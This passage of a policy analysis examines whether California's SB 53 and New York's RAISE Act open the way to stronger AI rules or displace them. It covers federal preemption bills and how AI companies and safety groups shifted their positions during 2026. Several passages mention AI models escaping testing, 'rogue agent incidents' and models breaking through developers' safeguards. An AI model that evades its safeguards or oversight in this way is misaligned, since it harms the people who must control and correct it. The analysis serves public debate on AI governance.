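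The two positions are logically compatible. FLI would contradict itself if it had called SB 53 sufficient, and Kleinman did not. An organisation that wants a prohibition could welcome the law by reasoning as follows:

1. Governments will need both the authority and the habit of regulating AI developers before they can prohibit anything.
2. SB 53 gives one important government some of each.
3. Supporting the law costs little.
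4. The law does not make a prohibition harder to win.

Someone could accept all four premises and still agree with MIRI that disclosure leaves the danger in place, because the law would matter only as preparation. FLI's two documents are also linked. The prohibition would last until the public strongly supported building superintelligence, so FLI is relying on voters to be cautious, and Kleinman's polls, despite their limits, suggest that many are.

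The third and fourth premises are the easiest to attack. Politicians and the public give limited attention to the risk of an AI catastrophe, and praise for small laws may use some of it up. If an organisation known for warning about extinction calls a disclosure law a landmark, people who trust it may conclude that the government has the problem under control. Legislators who voted for the law can tell worried constituents that they have acted. On this view, FLI would do better to say nothing about such laws or call them inadequate.

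Newsom had made a similar argument when he vetoed SB 1047, warning that the bill "could give the public a false sense of security" by covering only the most advanced models. SB 53 also covers only those models and requires less of their developers, so anyone persuaded by that warning in 2024 should have worried more about the bill he signed.

One would expect pause campaigners to make this objection. A limited search found no statement about SB 53 or the RAISE Act from PauseAI, PauseAI US or ControlAI, but it did not cover the groups' own websites, so they may well have published one. Even if they have not, their silence would be weak evidence of their views, since a group campaigning for a treaty has little need to comment on state disclosure rules.

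Little evidence suggests that FLI's praise did the harm the objection predicts. Kleinman's statement is three paragraphs long, other groups sponsored the bill, and supporting it did not stop FLI from launching a campaign for a prohibition in the same month. Attention may not be a fixed quantity either. By September 2026 state legislatures had more than 600 AI bills before them, 24 per cent more than a year earlier, according to the count that Ya Libnan reproduces. Most of those bills probably have nothing to do with catastrophe, and the increase could have many causes, but it makes it hard to believe that the 2025 laws exhausted legislators' interest.

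The objection is stronger against Kleinman's wording. He wrote that lawmakers were establishing "the same safeguards that exist for every other industry", and gave pharmaceuticals and aircraft manufacturers as examples. Companies in those industries generally need a regulator's approval before they can sell a new drug or a new type of aircraft, but SB 53 requires no approval. Kleinman could have welcomed the law and also pointed out that gap. His statement does not mention superintelligence or a prohibition, so a reader could not have told from "more work remains" alone that FLI wanted to ban the technology the largest developers were trying to build.

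## Whether disclosure rules lead to stronger ones or replace them

Kleinman welcomed SB 53 and added that "more work remains", assuming that a disclosure law would at least not hinder stronger ones. Incrementalists generally go further and expect the first law to help the next one pass. Critics fear that a state disclosure law will become the model for a weak national law that stops states from requiring more. The signing of SB 53 was consistent with both predictions, so legislators' actions in 2026 are better evidence.

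### How disclosure could lead to stronger rules

The incrementalist argument goes like this:

1. Companies disclose how they assess and manage risk, which gives officials evidence.
2. Officials learn to interpret that evidence and to keep the sensitive parts secure.
3. Practices that careful companies already follow become a legal standard for all of them.
4. Legislators or regulators tighten the standard when the evidence shows that they should.

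Different people have argued for different parts of the case that disclosure rules lead to stronger ones. Newsom's expert group supplied the principle behind collecting evidence. Senator Wiener's office says in *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING* that the group's final report, released on 17 June 2025, promoted a "trust, but verify" approach without endorsing any particular bill. Soon after SB 53 became law, Singer and Phillips-Robins described its measures as "evidence-generating" and suggested that other states, foreign governments and perhaps a future Congress could use them as a blueprint. Andreas Stuhlmüller, who runs the AI company Elicit, said in the senator's press release that the bill would "help give us all the evidence we need" for policy decisions. That is too hopeful, because SB 53 lets each company decide which tests to run.

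*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026), an essay by two researchers at the Institute for Law & AI, makes the fullest case for building up officials' expertise early. Winter and Bullock assume that within ten years AI could transform society as much as the industrial revolution did, and that nobody can yet say what such systems will do or how best to govern them. They also assume that governments will eventually have to oversee a technology with such large military uses, and that the institutions to do it will take years to build. They conclude that governments should avoid strict rules for now but prepare to regulate competently if the need becomes clear. Their proposal is "radical" in that it would have governments spend almost anything on these preparations, on the grounds that even a 5 per cent chance that a measure helps would justify its cost.

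On this view, laws like SB 53 give officials practice. An agency that has handled company reports for several years should cope better in an emergency than one reading its first. But Winter and Bullock doubt that states can learn much this way. They write that state governments generally lack the capacity to process detailed confidential reports securely and use them, and they would prefer that the federal government collect the reports. In California, such reports go to the state's emergency office. The Biden administration proposed a federal reporting rule that Winter and Bullock estimate would have required about five companies to send one email each every few months. The government abandoned the proposal after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it.

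There is more support for the idea that existing practice becomes a standard. Wiener's office said that SB 53 turned companies' voluntary commitments into law. In July 2025, before the bill passed, *The State of State AI Law* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2025) suggested that state bills built on similar principles could lay the groundwork for wider, harmonised standards. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think tank report covering events up to June 2026, found that this had partly happened. It compared six state bills, the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, the commitments that companies made in Seoul and a proposal by Anthropic. All nine called for companies to publish a safety framework and to assess and mitigate risks, although SB 53 lets each company decide how much mitigation is enough.

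A critic would have expected the same convergence, because rules drawn from what companies already do require little that is new and so are easy to agree on. CSIS also found that the strictest state proposals had failed, while those resembling industry practice became law. None of the newer bills it examined in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York included SB 1047's requirement that developers be able to fully shut down a model.

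To tighten disclosure rules once they are in place, Winter and Bullock propose audits. Auditors would check whether a company's policies are adequate as well as whether the company follows them. Winter and Bullock don't promise that rules will get stricter beyond that. They would accept stricter regulation only if serious dangers appeared, and if AI progress stalled, most of their preparations would be unnecessary. They think a treaty prohibiting frontier AI development is a bad idea and has no realistic chance of becoming law soon. They still ask people who want one to support transparency and audits in the meantime, which assumes that these smaller measures won't make the treaty harder to get.

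Winter and Bullock themselves weaken that assumption when they warn that systems of regulation tend to be "stickier and more path-dependent" than people expect. They use this as a reason not to impose strict rules early, but a disclosure system could be just as hard to move beyond. Officials and companies would get used to it, and anyone who wanted stricter rules would have to explain why disclosure wasn't enough.

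They would fix this by letting agencies update the rules. They point out that SB 1047 covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months of the veto, DeepSeek had built a leading model on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. The Legislature would have needed a new bill to lower the cost threshold. By this standard, New York's law is a better first step than California's, because New York's new office can add reporting duties.

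According to commentary from Georgetown MDI, a university data institute, transparency risks becoming "a ceiling" if the people who receive companies' disclosures can't check them. In 2026, California's emergency office and Attorney General were still building the expertise to do so.

### What developers wanted SB 53 to become

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, three weeks before Newsom signed it. Anthropic (2025) said it preferred federal rules to a patchwork of state ones, but that AI would advance before Washington agreed on any. It called the bill "a strong regulatory foundation" and suggested ways to build on it. It said the computing threshold might miss some powerful models and could need revising, that developers should have to give more detail about their tests and safeguards, and that regulators should be able to update the rules.

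Anthropic presented SB 53 as a beginning, but the further changes it asked for stayed close to disclosure and did not include audits, a minimum safety standard or a power to stop a release. Anthropic also read "trust but verify" more narrowly than the experts who recommended it. It wrote that SB 53 put the principle into practice through disclosure, while the experts had also wanted independent verification. Anthropic moved closer to the experts a year later, when it endorsed two California bills on verification.

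In its endorsement, Anthropic also warned that without SB 53, competition could tempt developers to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes. Five months later, with the law in force, Anthropic replaced its pledge to pause with one that depends on its lead over competitors. SB 53 can make all large developers disclose their safeguards, but it doesn't stop them from weakening those safeguards to compete.

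In its August 2025 letter to Newsom, OpenAI asked California to defer to standards set elsewhere. If California had agreed to do so for every duty, legislators could have tightened SB 53 repeatedly without affecting companies that met the outside standard. The enacted law allows much narrower deference. Singer and Phillips-Robins explain that the emergency office may accept incident reports made under federal rules with similar standards.

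A company can prefer one national rule without wanting a weak one. Complying with many different state laws costs money whether or not they make anyone safer, and a national law could be strict. By August 2026, OpenAI was asking California to strengthen SB 53. Its preference for uniformity would hold regulation back only if the national rule were weak and states could not go beyond it.

Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump administration, published *Be It Enacted* in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, soon after the signing. The piece proposed that the federal government require developers with large research budgets to disclose how they evaluate and reduce the risks of frontier models, a duty that Ball said built on California's law. Developers of widely used models would also have to publish a model specification, a document describing how they intend the model to behave. In return,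 states could not enact new laws aimed at AI pricing, discrimination, mental health or disclosure, though general laws on matters such as consumer protection would still apply. The ban on state laws would lapse after three years, but the federal duties would stay.

Ball's rule would cover more than SB 53 in one respect. His threshold depends on research spending, so the rule would apply to Safe Superintelligence Inc., which plans to release no product until it has built superintelligence. Without a product to sell, the company is unlikely to reach SB 53's revenue threshold.

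Ball doesn't want disclosure to develop into stricter rules, because he thinks government instructions on how to reduce frontier risks would probably cause more problems than they solved. While SB 53 was still before the Legislature, he praised it and the RAISE Act in Hyperdimensional's *What's up with the States?*, but warned that they gave future legislators an "easy hook" for turning disclosure into real regulation. Incrementalists hope legislators will use it that way. Ball's warning is some evidence that they could, since he would rather they didn't, although people who dislike regulation often have reason to exaggerate where a modest law will lead.

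Not all policy groups see disclosure laws as a first step toward stricter ones either. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* credits SB 53 with giving the state data on emerging risks. As the title suggests, the libertarian think tank likes the law for its narrow scope. Anyone with that view could welcome years of disclosures without ever wanting a stricter law.

### How a disclosure law could block stronger ones

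The opposing argument combines points that several critics have made:

1. Politicians feel only limited pressure to deal with catastrophic risks from AI.
2. A disclosure law lets them show that they have acted, so the pressure falls.
3. Companies that face several state laws ask Congress for a single national rule, and offer the disclosure duties they already meet.
4. Congress agrees and forbids states to require more.
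5. Congress then leaves the rule alone for years while AI keeps improving.

A federal standard can be a floor, which lets states require more, or a ceiling, which stops them from doing so. The argument is about a ceiling set at the level of SB 53.

In November 2025, ARI agreed with incrementalists that California could improve SB 53 later. But like the critics, it warned that a national law along the same lines could "lock in a standard that cannot keep up".

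The weakest part of the argument is the claim that a disclosure law relieves the pressure on politicians. Ball doubted that these laws would make the public believe anyone had "regulated AI". Newsom made little effort to persuade them; ARI quotes him as saying that the bill "does a little, not enough". *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports an NBC exit poll after the November 2026 elections in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. Some of those voters were probably thinking about electricity bills, but the result still makes it hard to believe that the 2025 laws had satisfied the public. It also casts doubt on Kovacevich's claim two months earlier that AI was not among voters' top ten concerns.

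The claim about companies has better support. By May 2026 large technology firms were increasingly lobbying Congress to override state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026). At the event the article covers, Andy Jung, a lawyer at the think tank TechFreedom, said that preemption would become harder the longer Congress waited, because states were adopting different laws. State laws may therefore make companies want preemption more while making it harder to get.

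### What other states did next

New York is the clearest case of a weak law replacing a stronger bill, because California's SB 53 gave Hochul a ready-made substitute for the RAISE Act. In October 2025, Singer and Phillips-Robins had thought SB 53 might help the RAISE Act's supporters, who could now argue that New York should at least match California.

By early June 2026, the Illinois legislature had passed SB 315, which requires independent evaluation of large developers, with the first annual audits due in 2028. CSIS notes that legislators in both California and New York had dropped audit requirements from earlier drafts of their laws. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, called SB 315 Illinois's response to those laws. Incrementalists can reasonably cite it as an example of one state building on another's rules.

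Advocates of gradual regulation can't claim that SB 315 followed their full mechanism. SB 53 had been in force for only about five months when SB 315 passed, which left little time for anyone in Illinois to learn from the disclosures. Legislators could see that the earlier laws lacked audits by reading them. ARI also reported in 2025 that legislators in Illinois and Michigan had already introduced bills requiring audits, and Michigan's dates from June of that year, before SB 53 passed. SB 53 probably influenced the wording of the Illinois law more than the decision to require audits.

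Audits might also achieve less than incrementalists hope. Ball expected them to make safety documents less substantial over time, because auditors outside fields like accounting tend to end up ticking boxes. A company that knows an auditor will check every sentence also has a reason to be less specific. Nobody can test these predictions in Illinois until the audits begin.

The two verification bills Newsom signed in September 2026, SB 813 and AB 1405, are what the first-step argument predicts, since California passed a disclosure law and then addressed one of its main gaps within a year. But Newsom said he was moving faster on AI mainly because of the Hugging Face attack, which SB 53 hadn't brought to light. Anthropic had written in its endorsement that the choice was between governing AI "thoughtfully today or reactively tomorrow", and much of what California did in 2026 was reactive.

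The attack may still have had more effect because SB 53 existed. Legislators had a statute to compare it with, and the finding that such a serious incident fell outside the reporting rules gave them a specific defect to fix. If so, the law's public failure was useful, and incrementalists could count it as learning, although it took an attack to reveal the defect.

California's example evidently wasn't enough to protect a bill much like SB 53 in Utah, a Republican state. HB 286 would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days, and some would also have needed a child protection plan. It cleared a House committee without dissent. On 12 February 2026 the White House told the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", and the bill died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's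 *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

The Utah case doesn't fit the replacement argument well either. An administration that dislikes AI regulation might have been expected to tolerate disclosure if it were a convenient way to head off stronger rules. The bill's Republican author, Doug Fiefia, later beat a sitting senator in a primary by 69.5 per cent to 30.5, perhaps for unrelated reasons. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Fiefia said in December that he would reintroduce the bill.

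Halt advocates could also point to Colorado, where notices took the place of stricter duties. In May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement for the state's 2024 AI Act that relies mainly on notices. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, said the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast. But nothing suggests that the laws on frontier models caused the change. The original act dealt mainly with discrimination by algorithms, xAI and the Justice Department had sued over it, and Ball was already calling its implementation a "nightmare" before SB 53 passed.

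### From executive order to a federal floor

The campaign to override state AI laws is older than the 2025 laws, so critics can't blame SB 53 for starting it, though SB 53 may have added to the urgency. The Senate rejected the ten-year moratorium on 1 July 2025, and later that month the administration's AI Action Plan recommended that agencies consider a state's AI rules when they award money. The Legislature had not yet passed SB 53. Trump's executive order of 11 December continued the plan's policy by threatening to withhold some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. It also set up the Justice Department task force.

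The order didn't settle much. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, replied that "an executive order can't block states" (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission voted to seek comments on a statement that federal rules could implicitly displace conflicting state AI laws. By late November, Broadband Breakfast was still asking whether either effort would produce a court ruling before Congress passed a statute.

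A draft bill in Congress is a better test of the replacement argument. On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. Much of it resembles SB 53. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), the draft would require large developers to publish a "frontier AI framework" and uses the same thresholds for revenue and catastrophic risk as SB 53.

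The draft would also have required an independent audit every six months, with full access to a company's records, staff and systems, and allowed fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. IAPP thought it "probably not a coincidence" that the draft appeared so soon after Illinois passed SB 315, since the draft built on that law's audit requirement. If IAPP is right, incrementalists can point to a sequence in which California supplied the framework, Illinois added audits, and members of Congress proposed more frequent audits nationwide.

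Critics can point to the same draft's three-year freeze on state laws about how companies develop AI. A group of 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter on 16 June opposing it. The audits, the transparency duties and the broadest limits on the states would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them. A divided Congress could therefore have let the federal duties lapse just as states regained the power to replace them.

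Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. Rep. Obernolte's office presented it as a uniform national standard that would prevent a patchwork of state rules. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. According to a summary by Rep. Trahan's office (2026), it would also let the federal government issue emergency orders restricting a frontier model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, with fines of up to $10 million per violation per day. The developer could demand a quick hearing at which the government would have to justify the order. Neither 2025 law gives a state the power to issue such orders.

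The FRONTIER Act doesn't match the prediction that Congress would copy a weak state law and stop there, because it would set much stricter requirements than SB 53. But if the federal rules proved inadequate, states could not add to them in the areas that matter most here. The emergency orders would also be the only way for any federal official to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk.

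The proposals differ most in how they treat state law:

| Proposal | Main duties on developers | Effect on state law |
|---|---|---|
| Ball, 2025 | Disclose approach to frontier risks; publish model specifications | No new laws aimed at AI in four areas, including disclosure, for three years |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Safety framework, risk disclosures, audits every six months | No laws on AI development for three years |
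| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Safety framework, audits, incident reports, compliance with emergency orders | No new duties in risk transparency, audits or incident reporting |
| Trahan's revision, November 2026 | Broader incident reporting, plus audits of AI used to build new models | Stricter state laws survive |

Trahan changed her approach after the November elections, in which Democrats won majorities in both chambers. On 19 November she released an outline that would change the FRONTIER Act from a ceiling on state rules to a floor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). She had not yet published the full text. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that she might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. A proposal that the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn released in March would also leave states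 some room, displacing only state laws that conflict with it, according to Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI*.

Incrementalists can cite Trahan's outline as evidence that state laws are setting a minimum for the country. EPIC's president, Alan Butler, argued in December that Congress should find the strongest state protections and match them. But the election results explain the move from a ceiling to a floor better than anything in SB 53 does. If Republicans had kept the House, the version with the ceiling would probably still be the leading bill.

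The White House also acted in 2026, though it avoided binding rules on developers. CSIS reports that Anthropic's restricted release in April of Mythos, a model that could find thousands of software vulnerabilities, led officials to consider government review of new models before release. The order that followed in June made this review voluntary. That month the government also used export controls to block foreigners' access to Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable. Neither step depended on a disclosure law, and the export controls show that officials could restrict a model quickly under existing powers.

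In September the White House reached a voluntary accord with leading AI companies. It created no enforceable duty and displaced no state law, so it isn't the federal ceiling on state rules that critics predicted. It may have eased some of the pressure on Congress to legislate, as those critics would expect of a weak measure. But Congress hadn't passed a law on frontier models before the accord either, and nothing links the accord to SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

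By early December 2026 Congress had still enacted neither a federal ceiling nor a federal floor. Obernolte said House Republicans hoped to pass the AI bill, which he had co-written that summer, before the new Congress met on 3 January, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). Industry was still asking for a single standard. Matt Schruers, head of the trade group CCIA, said at the panel with Butler and Fiefia that the real question was whether the country would have "a harmonized national approach or not".

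The choice matters most for New York. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act as introduced, the state's new office would probably lose its power to add reporting duties, which is the easiest way to strengthen either 2025 law. Trahan's version would probably let the office keep that power, though someone would have to decide which state rules count as stricter.

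## Whether either camp changed its position

By the end of 2026, several groups were asking for different things than in September 2025, but none gave the 2025 laws as the reason. Anthropic and OpenAI changed their positions the most, both mainly citing what new models could do. Halt advocates asked for much the same things as before.

| Group | What changed | Reason it gave | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
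| MIRI | Found policymakers easier to talk to; still wants a halt | Its book | Restatement, with a small update on feasibility unconnected to the laws |
| FLI | Added a call for immediate limits on using AI to build AI | Urgency | Restatement |
| Anthropic | Asked for mandatory testing and a power to block releases, then for a slower pace | The Mythos model, then escapes from testing | Update about how close the danger is, unconnected to the laws |
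| OpenAI | Went from resisting SB 53 to supporting laws like it, then asked for binding national rules | A jump in capabilities | Change of tactics after SB 53, then a possible update unconnected to it |
| Institute for Law & AI | Published a case for slowing down | Escapes from testing | Possible update, unconnected to the laws |

### MIRI, FLI and a private donor

In December 2025, a little over two months after Newsom signed SB 53, MIRI reviewed its year in a fundraising appeal that described its policy work at some length. Its Technical Governance Team had drafted the treaty, answered governments' requests for comment and joined the working groups for the EU's Code of Practice, where it tried to make the rules more relevant to misalignment. The team concentrated on the US federal government. Neither the appeal nor MIRI's newsletter that month mentioned SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

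The European code also centres on safety frameworks, so MIRI evidently doesn't consider rules of this kind too weak to spend time on. The simplest explanation for the omission is that the review lists what MIRI did, and MIRI had no known part in the California bill. The omission is therefore weak evidence of what MIRI thought of the law.

One change MIRI reported was that its conversations with policymakers felt "meaningfully more productive" than a year earlier. It credited Yudkowsky and Soares's book, which members of Congress had said influenced their thinking. This is a modest update on feasibility, since MIRI added that it remained to be seen how much of this would turn into action. MIRI was also writing to donors, which gave it a reason to emphasize progress.

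For 2026, MIRI's governance team planned to work out which steps governments could take at different levels of political will, including the first legislation needed to monitor chips, and to give politicians packages they could use straight away. These steps are meant to end in a halt, although the plan resembles incrementalism. Months before either law passed, Barnett and Scher had already asked which early measures would help build an off switch. A smaller governance programme would not show that MIRI had lost interest, because its fundraising fell short. It had hoped to raise $6 million but received $1.8 million from donors and $1.6 million in matching funds.

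In 2026 MIRI also started a news and analysis channel called AI StopWatch. Its memos that year covered China's willingness to cooperate on AI governance and an OpenAI model that had disproved a geometry conjecture. Both subjects matter to someone who wants a treaty soon. A limited search found no comment from MIRI on either state law, though one could easily have appeared on AI StopWatch.

On 24 September 2026, FLI, where Kleinman heads US policy, welcomed calls by world leaders at the United Nations for pacing and coordination, but said the urgency of the situation required practical solutions. Four days later its director of policy, Mark Brakel, called for pressure on AI companies to limit recursive self-improvement immediately. Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI to build more capable AI, which can then build even more capable AI.

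A limit on recursive self-improvement is narrower than the prohibition on superintelligence that FLI asked for in October 2025. But it would slow what may be the fastest route to superintelligence, so the two demands are compatible. Kleinman had looked to legislators in 2025, while Brakel wanted companies to act at once. FLI may have become less patient with legislation, or it may only have wanted something that could happen that month. A limited search found no later FLI statement about SB 53.

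Events in Congress gave halt advocates a better reason than SB 53 to become more hopeful. On 3 September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reported that the bill would also pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules were in place, and that it followed a series of incidents in which models broke through their developers' safeguards. Two sponsors are far from a majority, but the bill was evidence against the view that no American politician would propose a ban.

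At the end of 2025, one donor who wants a global ban on superintelligence published a list of how his views had changed that year. None of the changes he listed concerned the state laws. He had become more confident that a pause was the best policy, largely because it would also help with problems other than misalignment. He had also become more confident that peaceful protests work, after reading the research on them.

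He did bring up the laws when discussing whom to fund. Wiener and Bores, who had sponsored SB 53 and the RAISE Act, were both running for Congress, and he was considering donating to their campaigns. He thought their bills were a step in the right direction but far too weak to prevent extinction, and he wondered how likely the two men were to sponsor stronger ones. He treated the laws as evidence about the two politicians, so they might have changed where he gave his money without changing his view of disclosure.

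### Anthropic's move beyond transparency

Amodei published long essays before and after Anthropic changed its position, so the change is fairly easy to date. In January 2026, a month after Hochul signed the RAISE Act, he published *The Adolescence of Technology*, an attempt to "begin making a battle plan" against the dangers of powerful AI. According to Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast coming changes*, his remedies still included transparency regulation, export controls on chips, and research into safe AI. If the two laws had convinced him that much stronger ones were within reach, he would probably have asked for them then.

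By June, Amodei was calling for "more serious and binding regulation" in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration. Independent testers would examine the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. If a model posed unacceptable risks, the government could block its release.

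His main reason was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that he wrote had "scrambled the global cybersecurity landscape". He expected biological risks to follow, and thought serious risks from autonomous AI might come soon after. He listed SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois audit law as laws Anthropic had supported, but did not present them as evidence for anything.

The essay gives two reasons why Anthropic had previously asked for so little. One is that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take, so detailed rules might have missed the real ones. Transparency would produce evidence that legislators could later use to write precise laws. The other reason is political. Amodei wrote that measures such as transparency laws "are not enough, but they have felt like all that was possible".

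Under the first explanation, Amodei learned something about the risks that made strict rules wise. Under the second, he already thought disclosure inadequate but changed his view of what politicians would accept. Both could be partly true. Neither involves a change in his position on the sufficiency question, and both are compatible with his 2025 description of SB 53 as a foundation.

Amodei's first explanation follows the incrementalist argument, but by his own account the evidence that convinced him came from Mythos, a model his company had built. Anthropic would have known what Mythos could do even if California had never passed a law. SB 53 may have helped officials learn about such models, but Amodei doesn't claim that it did.

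The laws seem to have influenced the form of Anthropic's proposal more than the decision to make it. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the proposal published with the essay would apply to developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. They would have to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 15 days. The revenue figure and the deadline match those in California's SB 53, while the computing threshold is a tenth of SB 53's. The proposal would also go well beyond SB 53 by requiring risk reports every six months and independent evaluation.

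Anthropic changed its position again on 12 September, when Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier". He argued that companies should improve their models more slowly while they work out how to proceed safely, and gave the Hugging Face attack as an example of how companies are not fully in control. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* describes a three-stage plan. Companies would first let independent evaluators work inside them, then laboratories in democratic countries would coordinate, and eventually there would be some international coordination that included China.

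The proposed deal with China is the part closest to what halt advocates want. According to the Institute for Law & AI's article *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, it would limit the speed of recursive self-improvement and allow the two countries to pause AI development altogether if the risks were too high. MIRI's treaty would begin with a halt, whereas Amodei would keep one as a fallback.

Amodei made that difference explicit on 30 November, in a second essay on pacing. Common Dreams quotes him as saying that a stop or pause is "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes it can be built safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. MIRI's case depends on disputing the third reason, and Amodei had not changed his position on it. He had come to think that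 companies need more time to make AI safe, while MIRI's researchers doubt that any achievable amount of care would be enough with current methods.

He also suggested that a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build its successor. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, thought the periods were too short and said that nothing in the plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project objected to approving models one at a time, because nobody knows how to reliably determine what a model might later do. They feared that companies would "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". Critics made much the same complaint about SB 53. If it applies equally to rules that let the government block a release, stronger regulation may do little to bring halt advocates and incrementalists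 together.

Amodei said that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the first and usually the most expensive stage of training. The delay is better evidence of a real change than an essay or a policy proposal, although outsiders can't check when training would otherwise have begun.

### OpenAI before and after SB 53

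OpenAI had a bigger change to make, because it had opposed SB 53 while the bill was before the Legislature. Its tone had already hardened by March 2025, when Axios (2025) reported that top AI companies had moved from "begging for regulation" to projecting confidence about the policies they needed to grow and beat China. OpenAI's later calls for binding rules were therefore partly a return to its earlier calls for regulation.

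*How California's AI safety proposal could pose more risks* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that shortly before the California vote, OpenAI warned legislators they could be creating the "CEQA of AI innovation". CEQA is California's 1970 environmental review law, which many people blame for delaying housing for decades. OpenAI was in effect predicting that a modest paperwork rule would become much more burdensome.

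The Next Web reports that OpenAI came to support SB 53 only after Newsom had signed it, and then backed the New York and Illinois laws. By June 2026, OpenAI's *Public policy agenda* supported state efforts to align around all three. The July attack on Hugging Face came later, so it can't explain the change.

The laws more plausibly caused this shift than any other described here, but it doesn't show that OpenAI came to think more highly of disclosure. In August 2025 the company wanted to avoid a patchwork of state rules, and once California had a law, the easiest way to do that was to persuade other states to copy it. OpenAI calls this approach "reverse federalism", in which states adopt compatible rules that eventually become a national standard. Nathan Calvin of Encode, who had followed OpenAI's conduct during the debate over the bill, said that it "seems kinda like normal federalism to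 me".

The change may not have been purely tactical. Illinois added audits that California doesn't require, and a company that cared only about uniformity should have opposed them. OpenAI may have become more willing to accept outside checks, or it may have concluded that audits were coming anyway.

By February 2026, OpenAI was also endorsing broader rules. At a summit in India that month, Altman called for something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, said yes when asked that day whether the company was endorsing global regulation, according to Hindustan Times' *We endorse the need for global AI regulation*. But Lehane described something much gentler than Altman's comparison. He imagined national AI safety institutes, which are advisory bodies, gradually agreeing on shared standards.

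The biggest step came on 9 September 2026, when Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, called for mandatory national safety requirements and promised continued support for state legislation until Congress acted. The requirements would cover testing standards, independent assessments, cybersecurity and incident reporting, according to The Standard's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory safety rules after rogue agent incidents*. OpenAI also endorsed four California bills. It said it had previously declined to endorse some of them but had reconsidered "in light of the recent jump in capabilities we have seen".

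OpenAI explicitly said that its position had changed, but the reason it gave was unrelated to SB 53. NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models* called the announcement a reversal and linked it to public fear after the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's explanation and NDTV's are hard to separate because the attack itself demonstrated what the models could do. OpenAI also had an obvious motive to talk about rising capabilities instead of its own failure to contain them.

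OpenAI said that companies should not pursue fully autonomous recursive self-improvement "unless and until it can be done safely". Halt advocates say almost the same about superintelligence. But OpenAI also said that fully autonomous self-improvement is not happening today, so the commitment does not restrict anything OpenAI currently does. FLI's September demand would have limited what companies were already doing.

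Lehane went slightly further in an August interview. According to The Next Web, he wanted a national law with a pause mechanism. Such a mechanism could be anything from an emergency order against one model to a temporary stop for the whole industry, which would be a short version of what halt advocates want.

### Others who came to favour slowing down

The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) is an incrementalist organisation whose published views moved considerably during 2026. *Radical Optionality*, an essay by Winter and Bullock, had opposed both early strict rules and a treaty. In mid-September, LawAI published its article on China, which says that "the sensible course of action is to slow down". The article describes the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents at Anthropic and Google. It argues that a pause now could allow time for technical and political solutions while models are still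 too weak to, for example, disable a regional power grid.

The article then tries to answer the usual objection about China. The United States restricts China's access to advanced chips. If China expects those restrictions to last, better algorithms are its main hope of catching up, so it would be foolish to accept a ban on the automated research that might find them. The article therefore suggests that Washington offer China equal access to chips in exchange for a mutual slowdown. It compares this to the Cold War treaties that left the United States and the Soviet Union with roughly equal arsenals. Many people who want export controls for safety reasons would consider that a very large concession.

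An institute publishes work by many people, so the contrast between the essay and the article doesn't prove that anyone changed their mind. Winter and Bullock had also said in advance that serious dangers would justify stricter regulation. Someone who follows such a plan can go from opposing strict rules to demanding them without revising any principle, because the only new belief is that the dangers have arrived. Amodei's June essay has the same structure, and in both cases the evidence came from models and incidents.

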